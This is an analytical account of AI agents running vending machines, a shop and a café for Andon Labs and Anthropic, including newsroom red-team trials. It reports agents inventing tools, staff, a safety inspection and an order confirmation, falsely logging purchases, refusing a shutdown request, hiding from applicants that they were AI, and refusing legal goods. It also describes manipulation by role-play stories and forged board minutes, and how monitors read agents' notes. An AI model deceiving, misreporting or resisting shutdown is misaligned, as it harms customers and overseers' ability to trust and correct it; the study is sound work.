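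Anthropic compared this to the "spiritual bliss attractor state", a similar drift it had described when it released the Claude 4 models. So the shop did not create the tendency, but it gave two agents a reason to talk all night with nobody else in the conversation. The harm was mostly wasted computing, and firmer instructions eventually stopped it.

Clothius was a more successful addition, and Anthropic thought this was partly because it had a separate job. It took over merchandise from Claudius, which continued to sell food and drink. Clothius's job didn't depend on disagreeing with Claudius, so it didn't matter much whether it could.

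### Onions, a security guard and an election

A product engineer asked whether the shop would agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour Cash responded enthusiastically. It found wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound and proposed a contract for 400 pounds at the midpoint of $0.65, or $260 in total. The engineer would buy the onions from another seller in January. The shop would then pay the engineer the difference in cash if the price was above $0.65 a pound, and the engineer would pay the shop if it was below.

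No onions would have reached the shop, so this was a bet on their price. At $1.00 a pound, the shop would have owed $140, and it would have earned no fee for taking that risk.

Another employee stopped the deal by pointing to the Onion Futures Act, which Congress passed in 1958 after two traders cornered the onion market in Chicago. Seymour apologised for its "initial overreach" and cancelled. Anthropic wrote that the act specifically bans contracts of this nature, but that is doubtful. The wording in the U.S. Code's *Violations, prohibition against dealings in motion picture box office receipts* (2024) covers onion contracts made on a "board of trade" or under its rules. That broadly means an organised exchange, which a chat between an employee and a vending machine is not. Other rules on financial contracts might still apply, so withdrawing was sensible. But Seymour seems to have accepted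 both the deal and the legal objection without looking into them.

On another occasion, an employee reported seeing several people take things from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it didn't know who they were. It then offered the employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When a colleague pointed this out and added that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone, it replied that the CEO, Seymour, would have had to approve the job anyway, but Seymour's record of approvals made that a weak safeguard.

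Before Seymour started work, Claudius held a vote on what to call the new chief executive. One participant claimed that Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, had said every Apple employee backed a certain name. Claudius added 164,000 votes and, as Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution, praised the moment as a great event in the history of democracy.

An employee called Mihir then suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for it, and proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". By then Claudius had confused choosing a name with choosing a person, and it announced that Mihir was the actual CEO. Anthropic wrote that the project's overseers had to take back control and give the post to Seymour, but Petersson remembered Mihir resigning the next day.

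Employees also tried to buy gold bars below the market price, and persuaded Claudius to end every message with a particular emoji. The new price checks did little about most of this, because they applied to quotes and not to vote counts or reports of theft. Claudius had improved at ordinary sales but still tended to accept whatever people told it.

Anthropic's staff eventually lost interest in tricking Claudius, and the company lent it to reporters at The Wall Street Journal for a harder test. By then Andon Labs had machines in other companies' offices, where the novelty had not worn off.

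### Seven machines and six models

One of those machines went to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about two weeks after it launched its Grok 4 model in July 2025. People there called the machine the Grokbox. Backlund and Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that Grok talked more like a salesman and Claude was more emotional, and that Grok seemed harder to trick. They had no measurements to back this up.

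Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), published on 28 August, covers seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Six language models had run them, more than 500 people had used them, and total sales had passed $14,000. Seymour Cash's sales target for one quarter was more than all seven machines had taken since they opened. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, although Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in to help.

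Andon Labs anonymised its examples, so readers cannot always tell which ones come from Project Vend. One deployment had two agents for daily operations and a third as CEO, which matches Claudius, Clothius and Seymour Cash. The name of the business is a less reliable clue. "Vendings and Stuff" appears in messages from two agents, one running on Claude Sonnet 4 and the other on gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI. Either several machines used the name or one shop changed models. Some of the failures in the two companies' reports may therefore be the same events, and adding them together could count those events twice.

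Andon Labs staff read almost every conversation between the machines and customers. They could not also read everything the agents wrote to themselves and each other, so they used other language models to look for obvious misbehaviour as it happened. To save money, Andon Labs gave these models only short, overlapping stretches of text. That was enough to detect a threat, but often not enough to tell whether a statement was true, so from time to time a reasoning model searched much longer stretches of the record again.

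The agents also received a daily message asking them to reflect on their goals and actions. They could write private notes, which Andon Labs read after telling them nobody else would see them. This may work only for a while, because Andon Labs has published the method and later models may learn about it from their training data. Petersson also said his team had begun experimenting with stronger controls, such as having a trusted model edit an agent's reply before anyone received it.

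The monitoring found no attempts to collect sensitive information from customers and no refusals to undergo maintenance or be shut down. In the deployment with a CEO agent, neither of the other agents had tried to overrule or bypass it in months of work. This is mildly reassuring, though the overseers were built to catch clear cases and would probably have missed a subtle one.

Andon Labs found that every agent was eager to please, which makes it less likely that giving Seymour Cash a model from another company would have been enough to fix Project Vend's supervision. A different model might have had different blind spots, but it would probably also have been too lenient about discounts.

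### A Cybertruck for one dollar

The most expensive mistakes, at least on paper, came from one agent running on Claude Sonnet 4. It announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders. When a customer asked whether the offer included a Tesla Cybertruck, it said yes. The agent put the truck on a bill with three tungsten cubes and another customer's snack bundle, for a total of $14.

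Another customer, whom Andon Labs calls Mark, saw nothing he wanted and asked whether he could buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. A third customer, "Ben", then asked for a thousand of these credits. At first the agent treated this as $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless. Ben told it to do the sum properly, and it apologised and agreed to sell him $50,000 of credit for $1,000.

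It then let Ben pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. He spent another $13 during Happy Hour, when a Cybertruck was priced at about $1. That left him with $48,987 in credit, and he had paid no cash. Andon Labs put the loss at $49,000, which is about what the shop then owed him in goods at its own prices.

One customer had also steered the agent in a less obvious way, by asking it to include a trust score and a business score for the customer in every message. Ben soon had ten out of ten for both, and Andon Labs thought the agent was focusing far more on these scores than on profit.

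The spree ended when someone asked whether Happy Hour was financially viable. The agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance, estimating that it had taken $40 for goods that would cost about $493,345. It still listed Ben's $1,000 as a major injection of cash. Afterwards it cancelled Happy Hour orders. Andon Labs found that such a reminder, from its own staff or a well-meaning customer, was often enough to get an agent back on task. That fits Petersson's account of the all-night conversations, where no such message arrived.

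### Invented tools, colleagues and paperwork

An agent running on GPT-5, an OpenAI model, told Backlund that it used a script to log in to the company's Amazon account, fill the cart and stop just before the final click. No such script existed. Backlund asked whether it was lying, and it replied that the script ran on a server where he would not see it. When he asked for the tool's name and inputs, the agent supplied both and gave an example of the tool's use. After he threatened to replace its model or shut it down, it offered to "stop pre-staging" carts, which still implied that it had been doing so, and asked for someone with a card to buy an Apple Watch for $299.

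Backlund had invited some of this by first asking how the agent was interacting with Amazon, which assumed that it was. But he later said plainly that he did not think the tool existed, and the agent still did not change its account.

Petersson got a similar result from gpt-oss-20b. He asked who was on the team that kept prices fair, and the model described a pricing lead, a procurement specialist, a compliance officer and a business analyst. When he asked for their names, the model wrote in its reasoning, the text it produces before answering, that it had no names and should not make up real ones. It chose "generic" ones instead, and told Petersson that Alex Martinez, Priya Patel, Maria Chen and Luis Gomez reviewed every price together.

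The same model also fabricated a safety inspection when Petersson asked for the machine's latest monthly report, which did not exist. It gave him a made-up web link and a summary saying that the wiring was sound, there was no fire hazard and someone had repaired some worn hinges. It also said it had emailed him the document. In its reasoning, it wrote "But it's fine" after acknowledging that it had no document to send and could not guarantee that the link was real.

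Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution about an agent that went further. When his team pointed out that it had not placed an order and asked for the confirmation, the agent wrote itself an email that looked like a supplier's order confirmation and forwarded it to them.

Andon Labs itself gave different answers on whether to call this deception. In the podcast, recorded shortly before the report came out, Petersson said that monitoring had found nothing concerning. The report describes most of the false statements as unintentional and a few as closely resembling intentional deception. In a short announcement on the forum LessWrong, Andon Labs (2025) wrote of "deliberate deception" without qualification.

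The inspection is the best evidence for the stronger wording. The model had written that the facts were missing before it presented them, which makes this more than an ordinary hallucination. But its reasoning is muddled. It goes back and forth over what some unspecified policy allows, and reads more like a search for any acceptable answer than a plan to mislead. GPT-5's case is less clear because Andon Labs published nothing that shows what the model wrote before it answered. In nearly all the examples, someone asks for a thing that does not exist and the agent supplies it.

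### Where a person had to click

Hardly any of these failures cost anybody money, largely because the agents could not spend any. In Project Vend, Claudius could compare suppliers in its browser and collect payment from customers, but Anthropic gave it no access to payment pages, so it had to ask a person to complete each order. People also completed the purchases for the other machines, and they checked outgoing emails. Backlund said he would choose emails if he could have human review in only one place, because the agents placed many of their orders that way.

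| Case | Loss on paper | Loss that occurred | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 of credit for $1,000 | $49,000 | None reported | The agent cancelled Happy Hour orders after a warning; a person would still have had to buy any goods |
| Cybertruck for $1 | The price of the truck, less $1 | None | The same cancellation, with purchase approval behind it |
| Request to MIT for algorithms | Up to the $1 million that a customer pretended to have | None | Email review |
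| Laptops for $5 each | Almost the full price of each laptop | None | Purchase approval |
| GPT-5's purchasing tool | None | None | Backlund's questions |
| The pricing team | None | None | Nothing, but Petersson knew it was false |
| The safety inspection | None in money, but a false assurance about fire safety | None reported | Nothing, but Petersson knew it was false |

The laptops are the clearest case for purchase approval. Some users exploited a weakness in how the scaffolding identified people to pose as a member of Andon Labs' staff, and persuaded the agent to sell MacBooks at that price. Andon Labs admitted that better foresight would easily have prevented this, but argued that nobody can find every such weakness before launch. It therefore planned to keep a person in charge of high-stakes actions until both the models and the controls were more robust.

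The MIT case was also a little less absurd than the version Petersson told on the podcast, in which the agent wanted to stock its vending machine with algorithms. According to Andon Labs, the customer had asked for algorithms, and the agent's draft described Vendings and Stuff as a business that finds them for clients.

Neither safeguard applied to what the agents said in chat. Nobody reviewed the inspection before it reached Petersson, and an office manager who asked the same question in good faith might have believed the wiring was safe. GPT-5's invention could have weakened purchase approval itself, because a reviewer who thought a script had already checked the product, quantity and address might have approved an order without looking.

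Approval also depends on how carefully people use it. In September 2025, a tungsten cube engraved "This is weird" arrived without a note on the desk of Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist who had written about the shop. Levine reports in *Trump Media Discovers Nuclear Fusion* (Bloomberg, 2025) that Anthropic's best guess was that Claude had sent it. If so, a person presumably paid for the cube or posted it, yet Anthropic still had to guess who sent it.

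Human approval also took time. Andon Labs' staff handled refunds by hand, and one evening they did not respond for more than half an hour while customers asked for their money. The CEO agent, which may have been Seymour Cash, wrote page after page about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and the annihilation of its empire, and created many meaningless notes and tasks. Andon Labs warned that in extreme cases such escalation stops agents from using their tools efficiently. Any company that relies on human approval should expect similar delays.

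In August 2025 Backlund expected his team to eventually give the agents a spending limit and let them buy things on their own, once the models had improved. By June 2026 the agents could complete purchases on Amazon themselves. Claudius and Seymour Cash, now on a newer Sonnet model, had also divided the work more sensibly, with Seymour planning new projects and Claudius handling daily requests. Backlund told Latent Space that Seymour had recently ordered Claudius to step away from a purchase so that Seymour could make it instead. Claudius had already started the checkout and did not read the message until it had finished. Seymour replied that this was the third time and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job.

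## The newsroom trials at The Wall Street Journal and Fortune

After Anthropic's employees grew tired of tricking Claudius, the shop became hard to judge, because steady profits might only mean that nobody was attacking it any more. Anthropic wanted an adversarial setting it did not control, so it gave both the original and improved versions of the shop to The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. The reporters had no stake in the product, some question people for a living, and a funny failure would give them a good story. They were harsher testers than Anthropic's staff, but they were not typical customers.

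Most of what is known about The Wall Street Journal's trial comes from one participant, the technology columnist Joanna Stern, who described it in the newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). Anthropic gave the trial one paragraph in its December 2025 report and referred readers to her article. Stern agreed to the trial in mid-November, and it ran for three weeks. She stocked the machine and, for part of that time, approved its purchases.

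### The machine

Andon Labs supplied a cabinet with a large fridge bolted to its side and a touch screen for payment. It had no door locks or sensors, so it relied on customers' honesty and a makeshift security camera that Stern attached to the top. She received the deliveries, loaded the shelves and recorded what was on them. Claudius's inventory was based only on what she logged and what customers tapped on the screen, so it would still include a can that somebody had taken without paying.

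Claudius started with $1,000 and instructions to make a profit by selling popular products. Customers asked for goods and haggled over prices in Slack, as they had in Anthropic's offices.

### The first round

For about a week, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model used in the first office trial. At first, only a handful of journalists were in the Slack channel, and Claudius was strict with them. It wrote that it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". It turned down requests for cigarettes because of age limits and licensing, and expressed concern about selling underwear from an office machine.

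After the newspaper opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists, Claudius offered to buy the cigarettes and underwear it had earlier refused, as well as stun guns and pepper spray. The same model had refused to stock broadswords and flails in Anthropic's office, so its limits on weapons were less firm than the first trial had suggested.

Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent hours trying to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in the basement of Moscow State University. After more than 140 messages, Claudius gave in and announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", in which everything in the machine would be free on Monday from noon to 2 p.m., as research into a market without prices. Backlund had said in August that a false story built up over ten or more messages always fooled the office agents. Long needed many more than ten, perhaps because her story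 was so absurd.

Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it was violating a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. He had made the rule up, and even a real rule of that kind would have had nothing to do with prices. Claudius set every price to zero. Unlike Long, who had worked to change what Claudius took itself to be, Barry only claimed an authority that Claudius did not check. This may have been easier because the chat history already contained one giveaway.

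Around the same time, Claudius agreed to buy the PlayStation for "marketing purposes", along with a live betta fish and several bottles of Manischewitz, a kosher wine. All of it arrived, and Claudius gave it away. The newspaper later returned the PlayStation, and the fish stayed in the newsroom.

Claudius also made things up, as it had in the spring. One morning Stern found a colleague searching beside the machine for cash that Claudius said it had left there for her, though it had no way of leaving cash anywhere. *Anthropic’s AI vending machine turns communist and gives everything for free* (Patterson, 2025), a short article based on the newspaper's story and video, adds that Claudius offered to deliver snacks to people's desks, much as it had promised deliveries in person on 1 April.

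### How a PlayStation got past an $80 limit

Claudius is often said to have had a limit of $80 per purchase, but a PlayStation 5 cost roughly $500. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* (2025), a summary on a technology forum, mentions both the limit and the console without reconciling them. One Slashdot reader joked that Claudius could have combined seven gift cards worth $79 each.

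The limit did not exist yet. In the first round, a person had to approve each purchase, and The Wall Street Journal identifies that person as Stern. Claudius could place orders of up to $80 on its own only in the second round. Wilkins gives the same sequence in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine*. So Stern presumably approved Claudius's bad decision.

That makes the console a better example of how purchase approval can fail than of an AI agent spending money without supervision. The same safeguard had stopped another of Andon Labs' agents from supplying laptops for $5 each, but in that case Andon Labs employees completed the orders and wanted to prevent losses. Stern, who was testing the machine and writing about it, had no particular reason to protect its profits.

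The later limit also had a weakness, because it capped each order but not the total. Twelve orders of $80 come to $960, almost the whole starting balance, and Stern mentions no daily or weekly maximum. On paper, Claudius also had more freedom than in Anthropic's own offices, where a human still completed every order. Andon Labs' staff may still have placed the newsroom's small orders, even though nobody at the newspaper had to approve them.

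### The second round

After a week, Anthropic switched the shop to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive. Stern could read the private channel where Seymour and Claudius discussed the business. There, Seymour reported that it had stopped the free promotion and was waiting for sales. For a while, Claudius again rejected price cuts and special requests.

Long came back with forged documents. A PDF presented the shop as a Delaware public-benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. Its purpose supposedly included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's employees. Long also produced minutes of a board meeting that never happened, with people from the Slack channel listed as board members. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and temporarily stopped all for-profit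 sales. Stern thought the document looked very official but was obviously written by an AI.

Both agents were suspicious of the forgeries at first. Slashdot's summary omits this and describes them as accepting the documents as legitimate. Claudius warned Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and that this looked like a fraudulent attempt to usurp its authority. Seymour told Claudius not to follow any of the supposed board's instructions until Long got "Rob, Ashley, Caitlin OR Joanna" to confirm the meeting on the record. The two agents kept discussing it, and Seymour eventually accepted the board's decision, so everything was free again.

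Seymour's check was weak because it asked for confirmation from a board member but presumably took the four names it listed from the forged minutes it was trying to verify. "Rob" and "Joanna" may have been Barry, who had already tricked Claudius with an invented rule, and Stern, who was writing the story. Andon Labs had set up the business and could have told the agents at once whether the business had a board. Stern does not report whether anybody confirmed the meeting or whether Seymour gave way without confirmation.

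Either way, the agents had the right answer and then talked themselves out of it, much as Seymour had become less strict in Anthropic's office. A minimum price that neither agent could change would have helped more than better forgery detection. It would have kept prices above zero whatever the agents decided, whereas Claudius had detected the forgery and the prices still fell to zero.

### How much the shop lost

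The headline of Stern's article and the description of her video, *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine*, both put the loss at "hundreds of dollars", but in the article she wrote that Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red. These figures probably refer to different moments. Stern gives the larger one at the end of her account of the first round, and Patterson dates it to the same point. Right afterward, Stern mentions that the newspaper returned the PlayStation. If the loss was $1,100, for example, and the shop got $500 back, the remaining loss would be $600.

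This works only if "in the red" means that the shop had lost more than $1,000 in total. If Stern meant a balance more than $1,000 below zero, the shop had also lost its starting $1,000, for a total loss of over $2,000. Returning one console could not have reduced that to hundreds, so the first meaning is more likely.

The final financial result remains uncertain because Stern published no accounts, and the second round brought some sales and then another giveaway. Slashdot and Wilkins treat a loss of about $1,000 or more as the final result, but Stern gave that figure for the first round.

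### Why it failed, and whether that was a disaster

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius's context window might have filled up. This is plausible for the first round, when up to 70 people were writing to one agent, but it explains the forged minutes less well. Seymour had only recently written its own rule against accepting them, so the rule was probably still in the context window when Seymour gave in. Backlund and Petersson had also found this explanation insufficient in Vending-Bench.

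Logan Graham of Anthropic also told Stern that the model in the trial had fewer guardrails than the public versions of Claude. That could help explain the offers of stun guns and cigarettes. It's a weaker explanation for the free snacks, since guardrails mostly exist to prevent harm and giving away chips harms only the shop. The models' training to be helpful, which Anthropic also suspected as a cause, explains the giveaways better.

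Stern called the trial "a complete disaster", and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists it as incident 1313. Graham disagreed and regarded everything that broke as something to fix. He called the journalists the "most eloquent red teamers" he had ever seen. He said earlier models would have done far worse and that even this chaos was enormous progress. He thought a model like Claudius would probably be able to make its owner a lot of money one day.

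Stern's verdict on the shop is hard to dispute, because the shop stopped charging for its goods twice in three weeks. Graham is right that a red-teaming exercise is supposed to find such failures, and this one found some that months of testing by Anthropic's staff had apparently missed. His claim of progress has less support. Sonnet 4.5 recognised the forgery, but both rounds ended with everything free, and Stern gives no sales figures or dates that would show whether the second version kept charging for longer. Whether the failures were useful also depends on what Anthropic did with them. Its December report does not describe rerunning the trial and finding that the same forged minutes no longer worked.

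Stern thought AI colleagues were closer to reality than AI profits. Claudius had become "an oddly real presence" in the group chat, where journalists teased it, worked with it and tried to outsmart it together. It had nearly managed to find fresh emu eggs, and she asked readers to imagine an agent like this with a more important job.

### Fortune's trial

Andon Labs ran a smaller trial with Fortune before the magazine's COO Summit, a conference for chief operating officers in Scottsdale, Arizona, at the start of June 2026. About 25 editors and reporters tested an agent called Vendo, which was assigned to buy essentials for attendees. In the description of its video *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine for our Trip to Arizona* (2026), Fortune calls Andon Labs' technology "powered by Claude" but doesn't name a version. Petersson discussed the results on stage at the conference, so the trial also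 demonstrated his company's product.

According to Lichtenberg, the staff immediately tried to break Vendo. It refused to supply firearms, marijuana or edible insects. This was stricter than the law required, since Arizona allows adults to buy marijuana and edible insects are legal. One editor then used Claude to produce a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat the request as officially approved. Vendo rejected that too, and Petersson said he was relieved.

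The hotel letter's failure doesn't show that agents had learned to resist forged documents since Long's board minutes, because the two forgeries had different aims. The hotel letter seems to have been another attempt to get forbidden goods, and AI companies train their models hard to refuse such requests. Long's minutes were meant to get free snacks, and Lichtenberg describes no attempt to make Vendo give anything away. The Soviet story also took more than 140 messages to work, and nobody at Fortune seems to have tried anything comparable.

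Vendo did much worse at the routine part of its job. It received dozens of requests at once and lost track of several orders. It also recorded purchases in its notes that it had not made. Such a note can do more damage than a false statement to a customer, because the agent has no reason to recheck an order marked as complete, and the mistake may stay hidden until somebody asks where the goods are.

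Vendo finally ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods barely arrived in time. Petersson said the agent was really good at one task but became "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once. Lichtenberg does not say whether Vendo ran as several parallel copies, as Claudius did in the second phase. If it did, the copies evidently weren't enough to keep its records accurate.

### The request to shut down

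One staff member asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it refused. According to Lichtenberg, the refusal gave Petersson pause, and he speculated about AI systems developing a "self-preservation instinct". Petersson said with a smile that this "might be great news", presumably as a joke.

The refusal is very weak evidence of such an instinct. A shopkeeper that closes whenever a customer tells it to would be useless, and Vendo had just turned down other requests from the same people. An agent with no interest in its own survival would also refuse if its instructions were to keep buying supplies until the conference. Vendo may not even have had a tool to shut itself down. Fortune did not publish the wording of the request or the reply, which might have shown whether Vendo referred to its task, to the staff member's lack of authority or to itself.

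The staff member who asked was not one of Vendo's operators at Andon Labs, but was not quite a stranger either, because Fortune was hosting the trial. An order from Andon Labs would have been a much better test, especially if Vendo had then tried to prevent the shutdown. Andon Labs had seen no such refusal from its office machines in 2025.

The request for a human to take over was more reasonable than the request to shut down. Even if Vendo was right not to shut down, it could have passed the other request on to Andon Labs. Lichtenberg does not report whether it did. A human would have been useful, because orders were going missing and the notes listed purchases that had never happened.

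### Comparing the trials

| | The Wall Street Journal, first round | The Wall Street Journal, second round | Fortune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | About a week from mid-November 2025 | About two weeks, into December 2025 | Before the conference of June 2026 |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with Seymour Cash | Claude, version not published |
| Testers | A handful of journalists, then nearly 70 | The same newsroom | About 25 editors and reporters |
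| Authority given | Set prices; buy with Stern's approval | Set prices under Seymour; place orders of up to $80 alone | Buy items for the conference; limits not published |
| Manipulation that worked | The Soviet story; the false compliance rule | Forged board papers | None reported |
| Losses | More than $1,000, before the PlayStation went back | Not published separately | Not published |
| Outcome | Everything free | Everything free again | Goods arrived just in time, after lost orders and false notes |

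Vendo had the best result of the three and may well have run on the newest model, but too much else changed to attribute the result to the model. Fortune had about a third as many testers. Vendo had to deliver a set of goods by a deadline, while Claudius had to earn a profit from customers who wanted lower prices, so the most successful attack on Claudius may not have been possible at Fortune. Andon Labs had also had another half-year to improve its scaffolding.

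The two rounds at The Wall Street Journal are easier to compare, since the machine and the newsroom stayed the same. But Anthropic changed the model, the supervision and the spending rules between rounds, and Long started the second with a week's practice. Press reports did not always distinguish between the models. Wilkins attributed the PlayStation and the fish to Anthropic's "advanced new AI", although Claudius bought both while running on the older model.

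The customers may have mattered more than the model. In the same weeks of late 2025, Claudius and Seymour Cash were running Anthropic's own shops on Sonnet 4.5 at a steady profit. The newsroom had much the same set-up, and within about two weeks its staff had talked the agents into giving everything away.

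## The public shop and café of 2026

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm to the general public, and put an AI agent in charge of each. Nearly everyone who had dealt with Claudius or Vendo knew it was an AI, and many were there to have fun with it, but passers-by could walk into the new businesses without having heard of any experiment. Strangers applied for jobs, employees relied on the agent for their shifts, suppliers answered its emails and Swedish officials processed its permit applications.

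| | Andon Market, San Francisco | Andon Café, Stockholm |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | April 2026 | 18 April 2026 |
| Agent | Luna, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mona, running on Google's Gemini |
| Starting money | $100,000 | Just over $21,000 |
| Premises | Three-year lease, signed by Andon Labs | Lease signed by Andon Labs |
| What the agent handled | Brand, stock, prices, opening hours, hiring | Menu prices, suppliers, accounts, permits, hiring |
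| What people did | Greeted customers, stocked shelves, reviewed and carried out a dismissal | Made and served the food and coffee |

### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs announced the shop on 9 April, according to *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, an article on the payments news site PYMNTS. The company had rented a space on Union Street, in the Cow Hollow neighbourhood, and given it to Luna to "do whatever it wanted with it" (announcement quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*). Luna's only firm instruction was to open a store and make a profit.

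The fullest account of what followed is The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). Luna had internet access, email, a phone line, a company payment card and a view of the shop through its security cameras. This gave it more power and more information than Claudius had in Anthropic's offices in 2025, where Claudius needed a person to complete every order and could not see its shelves.

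Luna filled the shop with books, candles, art prints, games and its own branded merchandise. The books included Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people, and Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Luna also commissioned a mural, but each version it made of its logo, a moon with a face, came out slightly different. In the early weeks the shop had a great many candles, but its front windows were empty and there was no sign outside.

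Some of Luna's mistakes resembled those made with the vending machines. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them up for sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront, apparently because it had trouble with the alphabetical list of countries on the review site Yelp. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff schedule and had to email every employee to ask whether anyone could come in.

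Luna also claimed to have signed the lease, but Andon Labs had signed it. The shop's website described Andon Market as San Francisco's "first AI-owned boutique" and credited a slogan to "Luna, Owner", though Andon Labs rented the premises, put up the money and employed the staff. An agent that called itself the owner wouldn't mislead anyone in an office for long, but a public shop's supplier with an unpaid invoice would need to know who owed the money.

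In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, from the Division of Digital Psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, visited the shop but could not buy anything because its manager, Luna, was offline. Customers normally picked up a blue telephone and talked to Luna to make a purchase, and nobody had authorised the employee in the shop to take cash, cards or app payments. Torous and Noorily spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, which sent payment links that failed and instructions that contradicted each other, and sometimes did not reply. When their two mugs finally arrived, they were broken.

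The broken mugs could have come from any shop. The lost sale at the counter is more telling, because a person was there with the goods and could easily have accepted payment. An ordinary shop can usually keep selling while its manager is out, but Andon Labs and Luna had together designed one whose till stopped working when the manager had an outage.

### Hiring

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed, a recruitment site, and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after one call of five to fifteen minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, on the grounds that they had no retail experience.

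Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It said this was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse people and put off good candidates. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own announcement, lists this lack of disclosure among the behaviour problems the trial revealed.

Luna left out a fact because the omission helped it fill the jobs, whereas Claudius gained nothing by claiming to wear a blazer. Luna apparently answered honestly when asked, and plenty of human recruiters also keep the less attractive facts about a job out of the advertisement. But few applicants would think to ask whether the voice on the phone was a person's, so honest answers on request did not protect them much. Luna also rejected the curious students, who may have best understood what they were applying for.

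Andon Labs could have settled whether Luna should tell applicants it was an AI by adding one line to Luna's instructions. Leaving the choice to Luna showed what a model does when disclosure conflicts with its business goal, but it also meant that some applicants didn't know an AI was judging them.

Pay also caused trouble. In April, the local news site SFist ran a headline about the AI manager "paying female employees less". According to Fortune, Luna had hired only two full-time workers, so any such comparison involves very few people, and a pay gap could reflect a difference in experience. If Luna did set an unfair wage, Andon Labs would be responsible for it as the formal employer.

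### The dismissal of August 2026

In mid-August Andon Labs reported that Luna had fired a member of staff for the first time, and most headlines used roughly the same words. People played a much larger part in the firing than that wording suggests.

When the shop opened, Luna wrote an employee handbook with an attendance policy. One employee then began arriving late, eventually for 17 of 23 shifts, and the shop sometimes stayed closed for hours as a result. The problem went on for months, but a full-time employee works 23 shifts in about five weeks, so either this person worked part-time or the count covers only some of the shifts.

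Luna noticed the employee's lateness, gave increasingly serious warnings and arranged extra training, but took no step that affected the employee's contract. Meanwhile, the handbook was no longer in Luna's memory, and Andon Labs could not explain how it had been lost.

The employee also tested the limits in other ways, according to *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026), which cites Andon Labs' post. When they asked to buy snacks with the company card, Luna agreed and then reversed its decision, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. Another time they said they were going to a store, and Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was there to look after the shop.

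Eventually Andon Labs staff stepped in and asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules, then assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna found the policy and recommended letting the employee go. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Barmann says Luna ran through the termination process and informed the other staff, so it seems to have handled at least some of the communication.

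Luna then rushed to fill the vacancy. It recommended a candidate who may have been underqualified and who had missed the first interview appointment, even though the previous worker had been dismissed over attendance.

Barmann thought that the people behind the project had more or less led Luna to its decision, and this is hard to deny. They told Luna to look up the attendance rules and then asked whether a persistently late employee was still a good fit, which made the expected answer fairly plain. Andon Labs had found that all its agents were eager to please. That tendency could explain why Luna gave way to the employee for months and then gave the company the answer it expected. Left alone, Luna had kept issuing warnings, so its decision doesn't show that it would dismiss people without prompting.

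Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, concludes that agents have difficulty acting without a direct prompt. The Next Web goes further and writes that every important decision had followed a human prompt. That seems too strong, unless the original order to open a shop counts as the prompt for everything. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and picked the staff without anyone suggesting what to choose.

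The forgotten handbook is in some ways the most useful part of the episode. Claudius's plan to abolish discount codes had lapsed in much the same way, but forgetting rules does more harm when an agent manages people. Employees who see a rule go unenforced for months may reasonably assume that it no longer applies, then lose their jobs when somebody reminds the agent of it. Repeated warnings made this less unfair to the employee in this case, who would otherwise have had a good complaint.

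Petersson told reporters that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner, and that the trial had not shown AI managers to be more ruthless. But he also told the business magazine Inc. that AI companies are increasingly training models to be "more ruthless and follow goals", and that people might not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. The evidence supports what he told reporters about Luna. His comment to Inc. is a forecast about later models, and one reluctant dismissal by Claude Sonnet 4.6 is not evidence for or against it.

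### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs wanted to see what would happen if it moved the experiment to another continent and added "European bureaucracy" (from its own post, quoted in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*). It rented a space in the Vasastan district and gave it to Mona. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona's instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details for itself.

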